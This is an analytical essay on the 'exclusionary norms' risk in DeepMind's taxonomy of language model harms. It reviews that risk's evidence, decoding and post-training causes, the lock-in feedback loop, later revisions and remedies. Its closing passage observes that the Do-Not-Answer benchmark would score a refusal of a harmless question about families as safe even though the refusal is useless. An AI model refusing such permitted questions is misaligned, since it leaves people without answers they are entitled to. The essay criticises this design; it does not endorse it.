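# Exclusionary norms as a risk in DeepMind's taxonomy of language model harms

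## What the 2021 report means by exclusionary norms

An exclusionary norm is a social norm or category that, when treated as complete, excludes people who live outside it. In writing on artificial intelligence, the phrase refers to the risk that a language model will repeat such a category as if it covered everyone, for example by defining a family as a married man and woman with children. This risk category comes from *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a report by 23 researchers at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory.

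A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Training adjusts the program until it gives high probability to the sentences in a very large collection of human writing. Software then uses those probabilities to produce new text.

The 2021 report aims to help organisations that work on language models make responsible decisions, to inform public debate, and to guide researchers who work on remedies. Work on it began in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. It discusses harms from running models and mostly sets aside harms from training them. It also leaves out benefits, systems that handle images as well as text, and anything that would need abilities several years away. It describes 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards, such as leaks of private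 data; misinformation; malicious uses; harms that arise when people talk with a machine; and a last group that covers automation, unequal access and environmental damage.

The 2021 report labels each risk either "observed", meaning a well-documented problem that already needs a remedy, or "anticipated", meaning a problem whose likelihood needs further analysis. It labels exclusionary norms "observed", which seems a little generous. An appendix lists the evidence for each risk under separate headings for language models and other language software. The only work listed for exclusionary norms, Cao and Daumé (2019), *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, concerns language software other than language models.

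### How it differs from its neighbours

Exclusionary norms belong to the taxonomy's first area, "Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity", alongside three other risks: stereotypes and unfair discrimination, toxic language, and lower performance for some languages and social groups. The sample dialogues help show how these risks differ. In the example for stereotypes, which is borrowed, a model is given the start of a sentence about two Muslims walking into a place and continues it with a shooting. For toxic language, a user asks what to do tomorrow and the model replies with slurs. For lower performance, a model explains in English that dolphins are mammals but has no answer when asked the same question in Czech.

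The family answer is wrong only in what it omits. It is polite and fluent, attaches no bad trait to single mothers, and is in a language the model handles well.

Exclusionary norms are harder to separate from stereotyping than the headings suggest. Under stereotypes, Weidinger and colleagues also discuss a storytelling system that writes male villains but never female ones, an omission that shows up only when somebody reads many stories together. One way to separate the two is by what the omission affects. Leaving out female villains suggests something about which roles women play, but nobody doubts that the women in those stories are women. The family answer leaves some households out of the category of family altogether.

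### The definition

People express social categories and norms whenever they use language, so a model that faithfully reproduces the patterns of human text reproduces them too. Weidinger and colleagues hold that this happens "necessarily", and that language models are therefore never "value neutral". When a model presents a category as though it included everyone, its text denies or silences the people outside that category, or forces them into one that fits them badly.

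This argument has a gap, because human writing describes stepfamilies, widowers and grandmothers who bring up their grandchildren as well as married couples with two children. A model that reproduced all of it faithfully would include the minority uses of "family" along with the dominant one. Something else must cause a model to give only the dominant use, and the 2021 report proposes that the cause is the way software picks the model's next word.

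The sample dialogue, like the others in the report, is invented. A user asks what a family is, and the model replies that it is "a man and a woman who get married and have children". A note in brackets lists whom the reply omits: families that are not heterosexual, children born outside marriage, single parents, and families without children. The running text gives a slightly different version, in which the child must also be a blood relation, which would exclude adoptive families too. In the abstract, the norm is that families "always" consist of a father, a mother and a child. The word "always" matters because the reply would be true of many families but is a problem as a definition of all of them.

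*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a critique of ever larger language models, gives two subtler examples. The phrase "women doctors" implies that "doctor" by itself means somebody who is not a woman, and "both genders" excludes people whose gender is neither male nor female. Neither phrase defines anything, and a writer may use either without thinking. Both rely on what linguists call an unmarked default, the version of a category that people take the bare word to mean. "Doctor" needs no added word when the doctor is a man, just as "wedding" needs none when a man marries a woman, and adding one signals a departure from the default.

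Bender and colleagues originally used the two phrases for a somewhat different purpose, as examples of bias in what people write. They place them at the mild end of a continuum that runs through contested wordings, such as "illegal immigrants" against "undocumented immigrants", to racial slurs. They reasonably predict that a model will pick up such associations from its training text, but they did not count how often any model wrote "women doctors". The continuum does not quite fit the DeepMind taxonomy, which treats the mild end and the slurs as separate risks.

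### Serving a group badly and denying that it exists

Weidinger and colleagues take their evidence that software excludes people in this way from related technologies. Their main example is coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. They write that these tools typically assume two genders, so that a name like "Max" can be matched with "he" or "she" but never with "they". They credit this finding to Cao and Daumé but supply the "Max" example themselves. Cao and Daumé's original results are more uneven than this summary.

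Cao and Daumé coded the assumptions about gender in a random sample of about 150 language-processing papers that mention it. Of the 18 papers on coreference that dealt with gender as a social matter, 94.4 per cent treated it as binary. Only one coreference paper considered "they" for a single known person or newer pronouns such as "ze" and "xey". Cao and Daumé also took Wikipedia passages in which a pronoun could refer to either of two names, and replaced "he" and "she" with neutral forms. The accuracy of five freely available systems dropped sharply. The accuracy of human annotators did too, which suggests that part of the drop reflects lost information rather than a flaw specific to the software.

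Their most direct test used 95 English documents, drawn from Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, LGBTQ periodicals and fan fiction. About a third of the pronouns were "they" and 18 per cent were newer forms. The best of the five systems reached an F1 score of about 34 per cent. F1 combines the share of a system's links that are right with the share of true links it finds. One of the five had scored 60 per cent on a standard test set. The researchers then ran a simpler test of whether the systems detected the pronouns at all, even if they linked them to the wrong person.

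| Pronoun | Share that the systems detected |
|---|---|
| "he" and "she" | at least 95% in every system |
| "they" | about 90% on average |
| Newer pronouns ("ze", "xey" and others) | about 13% on average; none at all in two systems |

The claim about "Max" and "they" goes somewhat beyond these numbers. The systems usually recognised "they" as a pronoun, but the figures do not show how often the systems linked it to a single named person. The evidence for the claim is much stronger for the newer pronouns. Two of the five systems never recognised any of them as pronouns, which comes close to having no place for the people who use them.

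The other case is software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Weidinger and colleagues report that such tools "were found to be trans-exclusive". Their source, Keyes's *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), is a review of research papers on the technology, not a test of the tools. Keyes read 58 papers published between 1995 and 2017 in seven prominent outlets and coded how each one understood gender. In 94.8 per cent of them gender had exactly two values, in 72.4 per cent it could not change, and in 60.3 per cent it was a matter of visible bodily features. Most of the remaining papers did not discuss the point. In one paper, the researchers suspected that a photograph labelled female showed "a man in a wig". Keyes observes that it did not occur to them that the person might be trans. Keyes suggests auditing actual systems on pictures of trans people only as future work, so the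 study documents the assumptions that researchers built in, which are arguably more relevant here than test results.

The 2021 report uses these cases to distinguish exclusionary norms from lower performance for some groups. A system with lower performance for a group makes more mistakes about its members, while a system with an exclusionary norm marginalises the group "by denying it as a valid category". Keyes illustrates the difference with figures from a study of Twitter users, in which a gender-recognition tool agreed with the self-descriptions of 82 per cent of users who called themselves by words such as "wife" or "mother", and 86 per cent of those who used words such as "husband" or "dad". Better engineering could raise both figures, but the tool would still be wrong about every non-binary user, because none of the answers it can give is correct for them.

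Keyes goes further, arguing that adding trans people to the training data would not fix the technology. It would still assign people a gender from outside, whereas being trans means holding that one's own knowledge of one's gender comes first. On this view, an inclusive system for assigning gender without consent is "a contradiction in terms". Readers who don't fully agree can still accept the narrower claim that sorting people more accurately does not correct a list limited to two genders.

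Two things blur the distinction between worse service and erasure. First, when a search engine misses pages about somebody because it cannot interpret the person's pronouns, Cao and Daumé count the failure as both. Second, the clear cases all involve software with a fixed list of outputs, whereas a language model can write "single-parent family" as readily as any other phrase, and may well do so if the user asks a second question. When a model leaves a group out of an answer, the denial comes from presenting that answer as complete. This is a weaker denial than a form with only two boxes, and harder to detect.

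### The harms

Weidinger and colleagues say exclusionary norms may lead to either of two commonly distinguished types of harm, representational and allocational. Representational harm arises when language stereotypes, misrepresents or demeans a social group. Leaving a group out of a category it belongs to fits naturally under this type. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between groups.

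The family answer shows the representational harm. Allocational harm would arise if a system acted on the category, and the two examples here are hypothetical, projected from how the technology works. Cao and Daumé describe software that extracts work histories from résumés and assumes that a person's pronouns never change, so it would miss the earlier jobs of a candidate who has transitioned. Keyes describes proposals to control access to bathrooms by gender recognition, under which a non-binary person might be shut out of every bathroom in a building.

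The report also claims that exclusionary norms place a disproportionate burden, or "psychological tax", on people who do not fit them and on people "who are trying to challenge or replace them". The second group includes people who fit the norms, since a married father of two may campaign for a wider idea of the family. The report cites no study that measures this burden. Bender and colleagues similarly suggest that some readers may suffer the harms of microaggressions, small slights that wear people down by repetition, while others have their prejudices confirmed and go on to discriminate. The nearest thing to evidence is research, summarised by Keyes, in which trans people who had been misgendered showed effects on self-esteem and felt more stigmatised.

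It is uncertain how far that carries over to a chatbot's definition of a family. Being called "he" by a colleague every day is more personal than reading a general answer, and a single parent who reads such an answer once probably won't be much bothered. The case for serious harm seems to depend on many people encountering many such answers, some of them in systems that make decisions.

### The objection that every definition excludes

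A definition that excluded nothing would be useless, so leaving something out is not in itself a flaw. The classification scholars Bowker and Star (1999) write in *Sorting Things Out* that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another". They call this inescapable and not inherently bad, but they also call it an ethical choice, and dangerous for that reason.

Weidinger and colleagues never address the objection directly. They concede that defaults can be useful, since guessing that somebody called Ludwig is human, male and Western will often be correct, and a system that refused to guess might work less well. Readers have to infer their reply from the conditions under which they think an exclusion does harm.

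One condition is that the norm is presented as complete. This answers much of the objection, since a model can state that many families consist of a married couple and their children without implying that the rest are something else. Another condition is that the excluded people belong to a group with a history of exclusion. The report says these norms "almost invariably" work against historically marginalised groups. This condition explains why a definition of "triangle" wrongs nobody. But the report gives no evidence for "almost invariably", and its own list fits the claim poorly, because it includes married couples without children, who in most places have not faced exclusion comparable to that of the single parents and same-sex couples listed with them. The third condition is that the exclusion harms the person, either by placing a burden on them or by denying them an opportunity.

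Together, these conditions answer the simple form of the objection. The complaint is about partial categories that are presented as complete and harm people whom the same exclusion has already harmed elsewhere, not about exclusion in general. The conditions do not determine how inclusive a category must be. The report's corrected list still omits three-generation households and plural marriages, and someone has to decide whether a fuller answer should include them.

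Disagreement between societies is the harder problem, though some of it doesn't affect whether the sample answer is exclusionary. People who think children ought to have two married parents still call a widow and her children a family, so the answer is wrong by their usage too. But some communities deny what Weidinger and colleagues take as given, for instance that two men and their adopted daughter are a family, or that there are more than two genders. Calling a model's answer exclusionary in those cases means siding with the people who say the word applies to them. Weidinger and colleagues mostly assume this position, while Keyes argues for it, at least on gender.

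A model asked about families might avoid the dispute by saying that people use the word in different ways, which meets the completeness condition without settling who is right. This approach does not help a model that must choose a pronoun for Max in its next sentence.

In a passage on benchmarks, "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" notes that people disagree about what is acceptable, for example in judging toxic speech, and that this raises political questions about how to arbitrate between views and who the reference group for a given product should be. It calls for a broad community of stakeholders to help set the thresholds, but does not say whose view should prevail when they cannot agree on what a family is.

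## How a model comes to repeat a narrow norm

### Training text

The first cause that Weidinger and colleagues propose is the training text, whose categories the model reproduces. That text is skewed because much of it reflects times and places where inequality was normal, and because some communities produced far more of it than others. They give these reasons when discussing stereotypes, but the same reasons apply equally here. They add that a model can exaggerate a small skew in its data, which researchers call bias amplification.

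A later review of studies gives a rough idea of whose views dominate. *AI is changing more than your writing*, a USC Dornsife news article about the review, reports that models often align with "Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male" perspectives, and links this to English-language text online. Even when users write in other languages, the models often answer with American holidays or English-language films. The word "liberal" does not fit the family example well, since liberal writers are probably among the least likely to define a family as a married man and woman.

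Skewed text can explain which norm dominates, but not why the others disappear. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) makes the same distinction and argues that generative models would generally lose some variety even if their data reflected the world perfectly. The skew may be worse for definitions than for stories, since sentences that begin "A family is" could come largely from dictionaries and schoolbooks, but Weidinger and colleagues give no figures on this.

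### Choosing the next word

They suggest that the cause of the disappearance "may be" the common use of argmax decoding. Decoding is the rule by which software picks a word from the probabilities that a model assigns, and argmax decoding always picks the most probable next word. The alternative, plain sampling, draws a word at random in proportion to its probability.

Suppose a model writing a story about a married couple assigns a 90 per cent probability to a man and a woman and 10 per cent to a same-sex couple. Over 1,000 stories, sampling from these probabilities would produce about 100 same-sex couples, while always choosing the most likely option (argmax) would produce none.

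Many systems offer something in between through a setting called temperature, or T. The software raises each probability p to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all the options)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as T approaches zero the model approaches always choosing the most likely option. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.1 becomes 0.01. The same-sex couple's share falls from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent (0.01 ÷ 0.82), and the odds against it rise from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1.

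| Decoding rule | Stories with a man and a woman | Stories with a same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 1,000 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | about 988 | about 12 |
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | about 900 | about 100 |
| Nucleus sampling with a 90% cut-off | 1,000 | 0 |

Nucleus sampling draws at random from the most probable options, including only as many as it takes to reach a set share of the probability. In this example, the man and the woman together reach the 90 per cent cutoff, so nucleus sampling excludes everyone else.

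The example leaves out that argmax picks the most probable word, which may not belong to the most probable view. Suppose a model continuing a story about a married woman assigns 60 per cent probability to a husband, split evenly between three names, and 40 per cent to a wife called Anna. Each husband's name then has 20 per cent, so argmax picks Anna every time.

A bigger problem is that decoding doesn't really explain the family definition. With the same probabilities, plain sampling would produce about 900 definitions that mention only a man and a woman, and about 100 that mention only a same-sex couple. Although sampling can restore variety across many stories, each of these definitions would still be too narrow, and a person who asks once sees only one.

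The 2021 report is also inconsistent about how common argmax is. Its appendix says that greedy decoding, another name for argmax, "often performs poorly in practice", and that beam search and nucleus sampling give better results. Beam search keeps several candidate texts while generating and returns the most probable of them. Both methods still favour probable text, so the argument still holds, though less strongly.

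### The evidence on decoding

Weidinger and colleagues cite *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) for the claim about argmax. The paper studied the program that Twitter used to crop pictures. The program scored each point in a picture by how likely people were to look at it, and was designed to centre the crop on the highest-scoring point. The researchers joined photographs of two celebrities side by side, 10,000 times for each pairing of groups, and recorded which person had the top score. The program favoured women over men and, to a smaller degree, white people over Black people. White women scored higher than Black men in 63.5 per cent of their pairings.

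Those figures describe the whole program, so they don't isolate the effect of argmax, which always takes the top score. Yee and colleagues argue that argmax makes such gaps worse, because a tiny difference in scores leads to the same choice every time, and a widely shared picture then spreads that choice. They illustrate this with one group photograph, in which using the second-best point would have moved the crop to different people. They leave a "precise quantification" to later work. They say the argument applies to machine learning in general and suggest sampling as a possible remedy. The 2021 report took the argument from this study, which contains no generated text, before anyone had measured the effect.

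The taxonomy also misreports the same study, saying that an image tool "was found" to crop pictures to emphasise a woman's body instead of her head. Users had complained of this, but when Yee and colleagues checked 100 pictures of each gender, at most three crops per gender missed the head. Those crops were caused by things like a number on a sports shirt, and the pattern was the same for men and women. Yee and colleagues found no evidence that the model had learned a "male gaze", though they still think such a crop can demean a woman whatever caused it.

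In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) compared sampling with beam search in German-to-English translation. They adjusted the training so that both methods' translations scored the same on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Sampling recovered 35 per cent of the "she"s and 33 per cent of the "her"s in the human translations, while beam search recovered 4 and 2 per cent. Beam search also replaced female pronouns with male ones more often than sampling did, and never replaced male pronouns with female ones.

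The adjustment makes the comparison less clear, because the model used for beam search had been trained for only one pass over a third of its data, so part of the gap may come from a weaker model. But in fully trained models too, beam search and low temperatures pushed pronouns towards whichever gender was more frequent in the training text. That was male in English and female in German, where "sie" can mean "she", "they" or "you". This is good evidence that decoding favours whichever form is more common.

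Results for newer systems are less clear-cut. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had models write stories about people in 60 occupations. With Qwen2.5, which writes word by word from left to right, argmax raised the share of female main characters only from 78.6 to 81.7 per cent. Shifts within single occupations may be larger, but this average change is far from the all-or-nothing result in the worked example.

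Che and colleagues found a much larger effect in diffusion language models, which fill in the blanks of a text in varying order. One such model, LLaDA, assigned a 66 per cent probability to a story's manager being a woman, but its default decoding rule produced a female manager in only 21 per cent of stories. The rule fills in the words with the highest confidence first, and they show that this tends to produce a male-leaning context before the first pronoun appears.

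Raising the temperature only sometimes makes a model's output less narrow, which suggests that decoding is not the main cause. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the rate of social bias in code written by Llama-3.1-8B from about 0.51 to 0.43, but barely changed the rate for models with built-in reasoning. In a Nepali test, *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that average agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 over the same temperature range. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), researchers prompted Phi-3 to answer as members of different social groups, and its answers stayed too uniform even at high temperatures. This suggests that the narrowness lay in the model's probabilities rather than in how software sampled from them.

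### Common words and rare answers

The 2021 report's only example from a model that generates text is a finding about GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 the beginnings of factual statements, such as "Obama was born in", and had it finish them by choosing the most probable token (a word or part of a word) at each step. When the right answer was a rare name, the model often wrote a common one, such as "America". They call this common token bias.

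The paper gives no figure for how often the "America" error occurred, but it does give figures for a second test. GPT-3 had to sort texts into 14 equally frequent topics, and it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". In general, the more common a topic's name was in ordinary writing, the more often the model chose it (the correlation was 0.67).

An error of this kind can support a claim about social categories when the text makes one answer correct. If a story says that Maria is married to a woman and the model then mentions her husband, a frequent word has replaced the correct one, as "America" did. The family definition is different because no rarer answer would be correct. Its fault is that it is incomplete, which common token bias does not explain.

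The remedy doesn't transfer well either. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 an empty input such as "N/A", measured the probability it assigned to each answer, and rescaled the probabilities until all the answers were equally likely for that input. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. To do the same with kinds of family, someone would first have to decide that a married couple, a single parent and a three-generation household should start out equally likely, and an accuracy test can't settle whether they should.

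Favouring the common answer is also often useful, as when a model guesses that somebody called Ludwig is a man. Weidinger and colleagues accept that there may be a trade-off between such guesses and more inclusive language, but they don't estimate its size. Roberts and colleagues provide one measure. Their fully trained system scored 14 BLEU points higher when it searched for the most probable translation instead of sampling, so an operator who switched to sampling to restore references to women would lose accuracy.

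### Narrowing during post-training

The 2021 report does not list post-training as a cause of exclusionary norms. Post-training is the further training that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Developers typically train the model on example answers, then train it to prefer the better of two answers. They often add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that meet some standard.

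Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed these steps in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish every stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The two finished assistants, Think and Instruct, kept 38 and 34 per cent of the original model's variety. Their answers converged in content, though the vocabulary stayed varied. Think lost most of its variety in the first stage, when it was trained on answers from only two other models. On a set of prompts about contested values, the loss reached 78 per cent.

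Some of this loss of variety is welcome, because some of the lost answers were wrong. Reduced variety among correct answers accounted for only 38 per cent of the drop on one coding test, but 83 per cent on a test of following instructions.

In the story example, post-training might move the probabilities from 90 and 10 to 99 and 1. Plain sampling would then produce about 10 same-sex couples in 1,000 stories. Restoring the original 100 would take a temperature of about 2.1, which would probably turn the rest of the text into nonsense.

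The narrowing may come partly from the people who rate the answers, who tend to favour typical answers even when the alternatives are equally correct, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). The paper's own experiments show that training on example answers doesn't always narrow a model, and that some models end up more varied than their target. But *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) finds that adding more post-training examples reduced variety further, and that larger models were less varied than smaller ones only after post-training.

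The most ambitious claim is that different models now give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found that they repeated themselves and one another. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request look fairly similar. Between 20 and 32 per cent of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the earlier paper's threshold for sameness. After allowing for this, they still found some excess similarity. Of the answers they collected to a request for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent compared it to a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so users can still get less common answers by asking for them.

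These studies measure variety, which isn't the same as inclusion. A model that answered every question about families with "Families take many forms" would score very low on variety but exclude almost nobody. Post-training could teach a model that sentence as easily as a narrow one. The risk is greater in stories, where the model has to choose particular people to write about.

### Lock-in and the feedback loop

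Weidinger and colleagues also worry that a model trained on text from one period will preserve that period's norms while society changes. They call this value lock-in, and borrow the theorist Donna Haraway's phrase "frozen moments" for technologies that preserve a temporary social arrangement. For example, writers once called any doctor "he" by default and now also use "she" or "they", and "queer" was widely used as a slur until LGBT+ people reclaimed it. A model trained only on the older usage would keep repeating it, and might make the next such change harder.

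DeepMind's taxonomy cites indirect evidence that a language model can lock in the norms of the period its training data comes from. Language models are worse at predicting text written after that period. Making the model larger does not fix this, but updating it with newer text helps. These findings are about accuracy rather than norms, but they suggest that lock-in depends on how often developers retrain their models. Retraining helps less if older text still makes up most of the data.

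A feedback loop could undo the benefit of retraining. A model repeats a norm, people pick it up in their own language, their writing enters the next training set, and the next model repeats the norm more strongly. Weidinger and colleagues write that one can "envisage" this loop, and researchers have since looked for parts of it.

*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) tested whether people pick up a model's language by looking in speech for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve". The pattern was detectable across 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. Because speakers often script their talks, the researchers also collected about 1.4 million podcast episodes, and they report a measurable influence on spoken language. But picking up a word is a much smaller change than picking up an idea of what a family is.

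Model-generated text can also return to training data without people first repeating it in speech. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates from more than five million pages that the share of web pages containing such text rose from near zero before 2022 to nearly 25 per cent by August 2026. Such text is least common on the pages most central in the web's network of links.

The loop narrows language only if at least one of its steps narrows it. In the story example, if a model samples from its learned distribution without adjustment, 10 per cent of the couples in its stories will be same-sex, as in its training data, and the next model will learn the same share. If a quarter of the next model's training stories came from software running at temperature 0.5, the share would fall to about 7.8 per cent.

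*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models the whole feedback loop mathematically, with many users and one AI system all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user treats the system's answer as independent evidence, although it partly reflects what users told it earlier, so everyone counts the same beliefs twice. The group settles on a false belief whenever the number of users, multiplied by the system's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the system, exceeds one. With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The model assumes that the quantity has a true value, but the proper meaning of "family" may not have one.

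Qiu and colleagues then analysed a year of real conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models. On moral, political and religious subjects, the variety of ideas in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. Variety turned downwards at all three version changes they could test. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two results were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence, which seems right. The findings make the loop more plausible than it was in 2021, but they don't show that the loop has entrenched any particular norm.

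### How much of the 2021 evidence concerns text

The 2021 report's section on exclusionary norms gives four empirical examples: coreference tools, GPT-3's common token bias, Twitter's cropping program and software that guesses gender from photographs. Only the GPT-3 study tested a model that generates text, and the model's errors were about facts and topic labels. The finding about text written after a model's training data was collected also involves language models, but it measures how well they predict that text. None of this work shows a language model giving a narrow account of families, gender or any other social category.

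For language models in 2021, then, "anticipated" would have been a better label than "observed". For stereotypes, by comparison, the appendix lists six studies of language models. The report gave decent reasons for expecting the problem, but better evidence was available. A year before the report, Roberts and colleagues published a test of a translation system, which does generate text, and found that its output lost most of the female pronouns.

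## How the category was revised, reused and dropped

### The 2022 revision

In June 2022, six months after the report, the DeepMind team presented a condensed version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The paper keeps the six areas and 21 risks, including exclusionary norms, but omits most of the examples in the section on that risk.

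| | 2021 report | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the area | Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity | Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion |
| Family in the running text | Married parents "of male and female gender" with a blood-related child | "Heterosexual married parents" with a blood-related child |
| Sample dialogue | "What is a family?" | None |
| Examples of wording | "Women doctors" and "both genders" | "Women doctors" |
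| Technical cause | Argmax decoding | None |
| The name "Max" | Example in the main text | Footnote |
| Image cropping and gender recognition | Two of the examples | Absent |
| Common token bias | One example among several | The only item under "Evidence" |
| Trade-off with useful guesses ("Ludwig") | Discussed | Absent |

The new wording of the family example changes little. The old wording described the couple's genders, while "heterosexual" describes a person's orientation. Read literally, the new wording would therefore exclude a bisexual woman married to a man, though this was presumably unintended.

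Dropping the argmax explanation matters more. In their background section, Weidinger and colleagues now describe a language model as producing a probability distribution "from which samples can be drawn", which fits poorly with the earlier claim about argmax. Removing that claim was probably wise, given how thin the evidence was, but they put nothing in its place. As a result, they don't explain why a model that mirrors its training text would lose the minority uses of "family".

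Weidinger and colleagues also tightened the meaning of "observed", which now applies to risks that researchers have already found in language models. This may explain several of the cuts, since neither the cropping program nor the gender-recognition tools were language models. Exclusionary norms is still labelled "observed", but with less evidence than before. The remaining evidence is GPT-3's tendency to answer with common names. To illustrate it, they add the example of Keetmanshoop, a town in Namibia, as a correct answer that a model might overlook, and write that such "rare entities" can become "marginalised". This stretches the word a long way, since failing to name a Namibian town does not deny any group's existence. For stereotypes, by comparison, they cite tests of GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and DeepMind's own model Gopher.

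The 2021 report warned that using models to write things like film scripts could make public discourse more uniform. The 2022 section leaves out both this warning and the feedback loop, which looks odd in hindsight because researchers later tested parts of that loop.

### The remedies

The 2021 section offered only one remedy, which was to keep updating a model with broader and newer data. The 2022 paper adds a passage on remedies that repeats this one and lists three more: better representation of marginalised groups, retrieval from an external collection of text, and further training on chosen answers.

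Better representation addresses the skew in the training text but does not guarantee a different output. In the earlier example of stories about married couples, if the share of same-sex couples rose from 10 to 20 per cent, software that always chose the most likely option would still leave them out of every story.

Retrieval splits a system into a language model and a store of documents that the model consults before answering. Operators can then change what the system draws on by editing the documents, which is much cheaper than retraining. Retrieval and continual updating mainly address value lock-in. They help when current writing is broader than old writing, as with "queer", but do little if the newest dictionary in the store still defines a family as a married couple with children.

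Fine-tuning, the last remedy, comes closest to addressing the complaint because it lets developers show the model what a better answer looks like. Weidinger and colleagues take it from Solaiman and Dennison's (2021) *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, an OpenAI study of GPT-3.

Solaiman and Dennison began by choosing eight sensitive topics and writing a position on each. Their position on relationships was that standards depend on culture and are for the people involved to agree on. They argued that promoting a single standard "risks reinforcing unhealthy, unattainable, or imperialist ideals", an argument very close to the objection to the family definition.

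They then assembled 80 questions, and a professional writer answered them. Seventy covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten targeted topics on which GPT-3 had done badly, and the 2022 paper quotes one of these as its example, "What makes a person beautiful?" The writer answered that standards of beauty differ between people, cultures and generations. Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3 on the answers. They also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, to check whether good prose alone would have the same effect.

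They wrote 40 more test questions, five on each topic, and collected three answers to each from every model. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. The largest model improved on every topic, though by very different amounts.

| Topic | GPT-3 before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
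| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

When asked who the most beautiful person is, the original model produced a description of an old man without a wife who was "healthy, wealthy and wise". The fine-tuned model's answer was that it depends on whom you ask. The control models did not show comparable gains. The fine-tuned model scored within one percentage point of the original on most tests of general ability, such as arithmetic and trivia.

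This was an impressive result for 80 answers. Thirty-four of the 40 test questions resembled nothing in the training set, so the model seems to have learned a general way of answering. It might well have applied this to "What is a family?", but that was not among the 40 questions. The closest was "Should two men be allowed to marry?"

The scores also measure agreement with positions the researchers chose, rather than inclusiveness. Solaiman and Dennison say the method could in theory support "nearly any position". A developer who wanted a model to define a family as a married man and woman could presumably train it to do so with a few dozen answers too.

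Even well-intentioned fine-tuning can replace one default with another. Solaiman and Dennison had each model continue phrases such as "Muslims are" and looked at the most common descriptive word. For the largest model, it changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", which they describe as a new bias. A single top word is weak evidence, but it shows how hard it is to predict what a small training set will do to subjects it barely covers. The 2022 paper recommends their study as a remedy for exclusionary norms, but the study's own gender test covered only "she" and "he". A footnote acknowledges that the method could not identify "they" used for one person.

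Training on example answers has since become a routine stage of post-training, and the experiment is now mostly of historical interest. In measurements by Karouzos and colleagues, one of the Olmo 3 assistants lost most of the variety in its answers at this stage. The technique can therefore broaden what a model says about families while narrowing the range of its answers overall. Much of the effect depends on what the example answers contain and who writes them.

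There has been less progress on who should write them. Solaiman and Dennison concede that their positions reflect "one cultural lens", that of the United States, and warn that setting positions for large groups risks marginalising the minorities within them. Four years later, Sorensen observed in a doctoral thesis, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), that most research on fitting AI systems to human values still assumed that preferences are "monolithic".

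### A benchmark with no place for it

Other researchers soon used the taxonomy to build tests. In *Do-Not-Answer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) built a set of 939 prompts that a responsible model should not simply comply with. They started from the six areas of the 2021 report and dropped the last, on automation, access and the environment, because they were testing text-only models that cannot operate other software. They divided the remaining five areas into 12 types of harm and 61 specific risks.

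Their version of the first area still has "Exclusion" in its title. It lists stereotypes and unfair discrimination (95 prompts), toxic language (53) and adult content (28), which is new. It has no entry for exclusionary norms or for lower performance for some languages and groups, and the main text doesn't explain why.

The most likely reason is the benchmark's design. Wang and colleagues wanted only prompts that a model should refuse or refute, because people and software can easily judge whether it has done so. They had GPT-4 draft the prompts, and when a draft was harmless in some situations, such as "How can I scare someone?", they either added a dangerous context or discarded it. "What is a family?" is a harmless question that deserves an answer, so it would not have passed that step.

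Their scoring also would not have distinguished a narrow definition of a family from a generous one, because both follow the instruction. Annotators sorted responses into six categories, and a response that directly follows the instruction normally counts as harmful. A refusal would have scored as safe, though it would be useless to the person asking.

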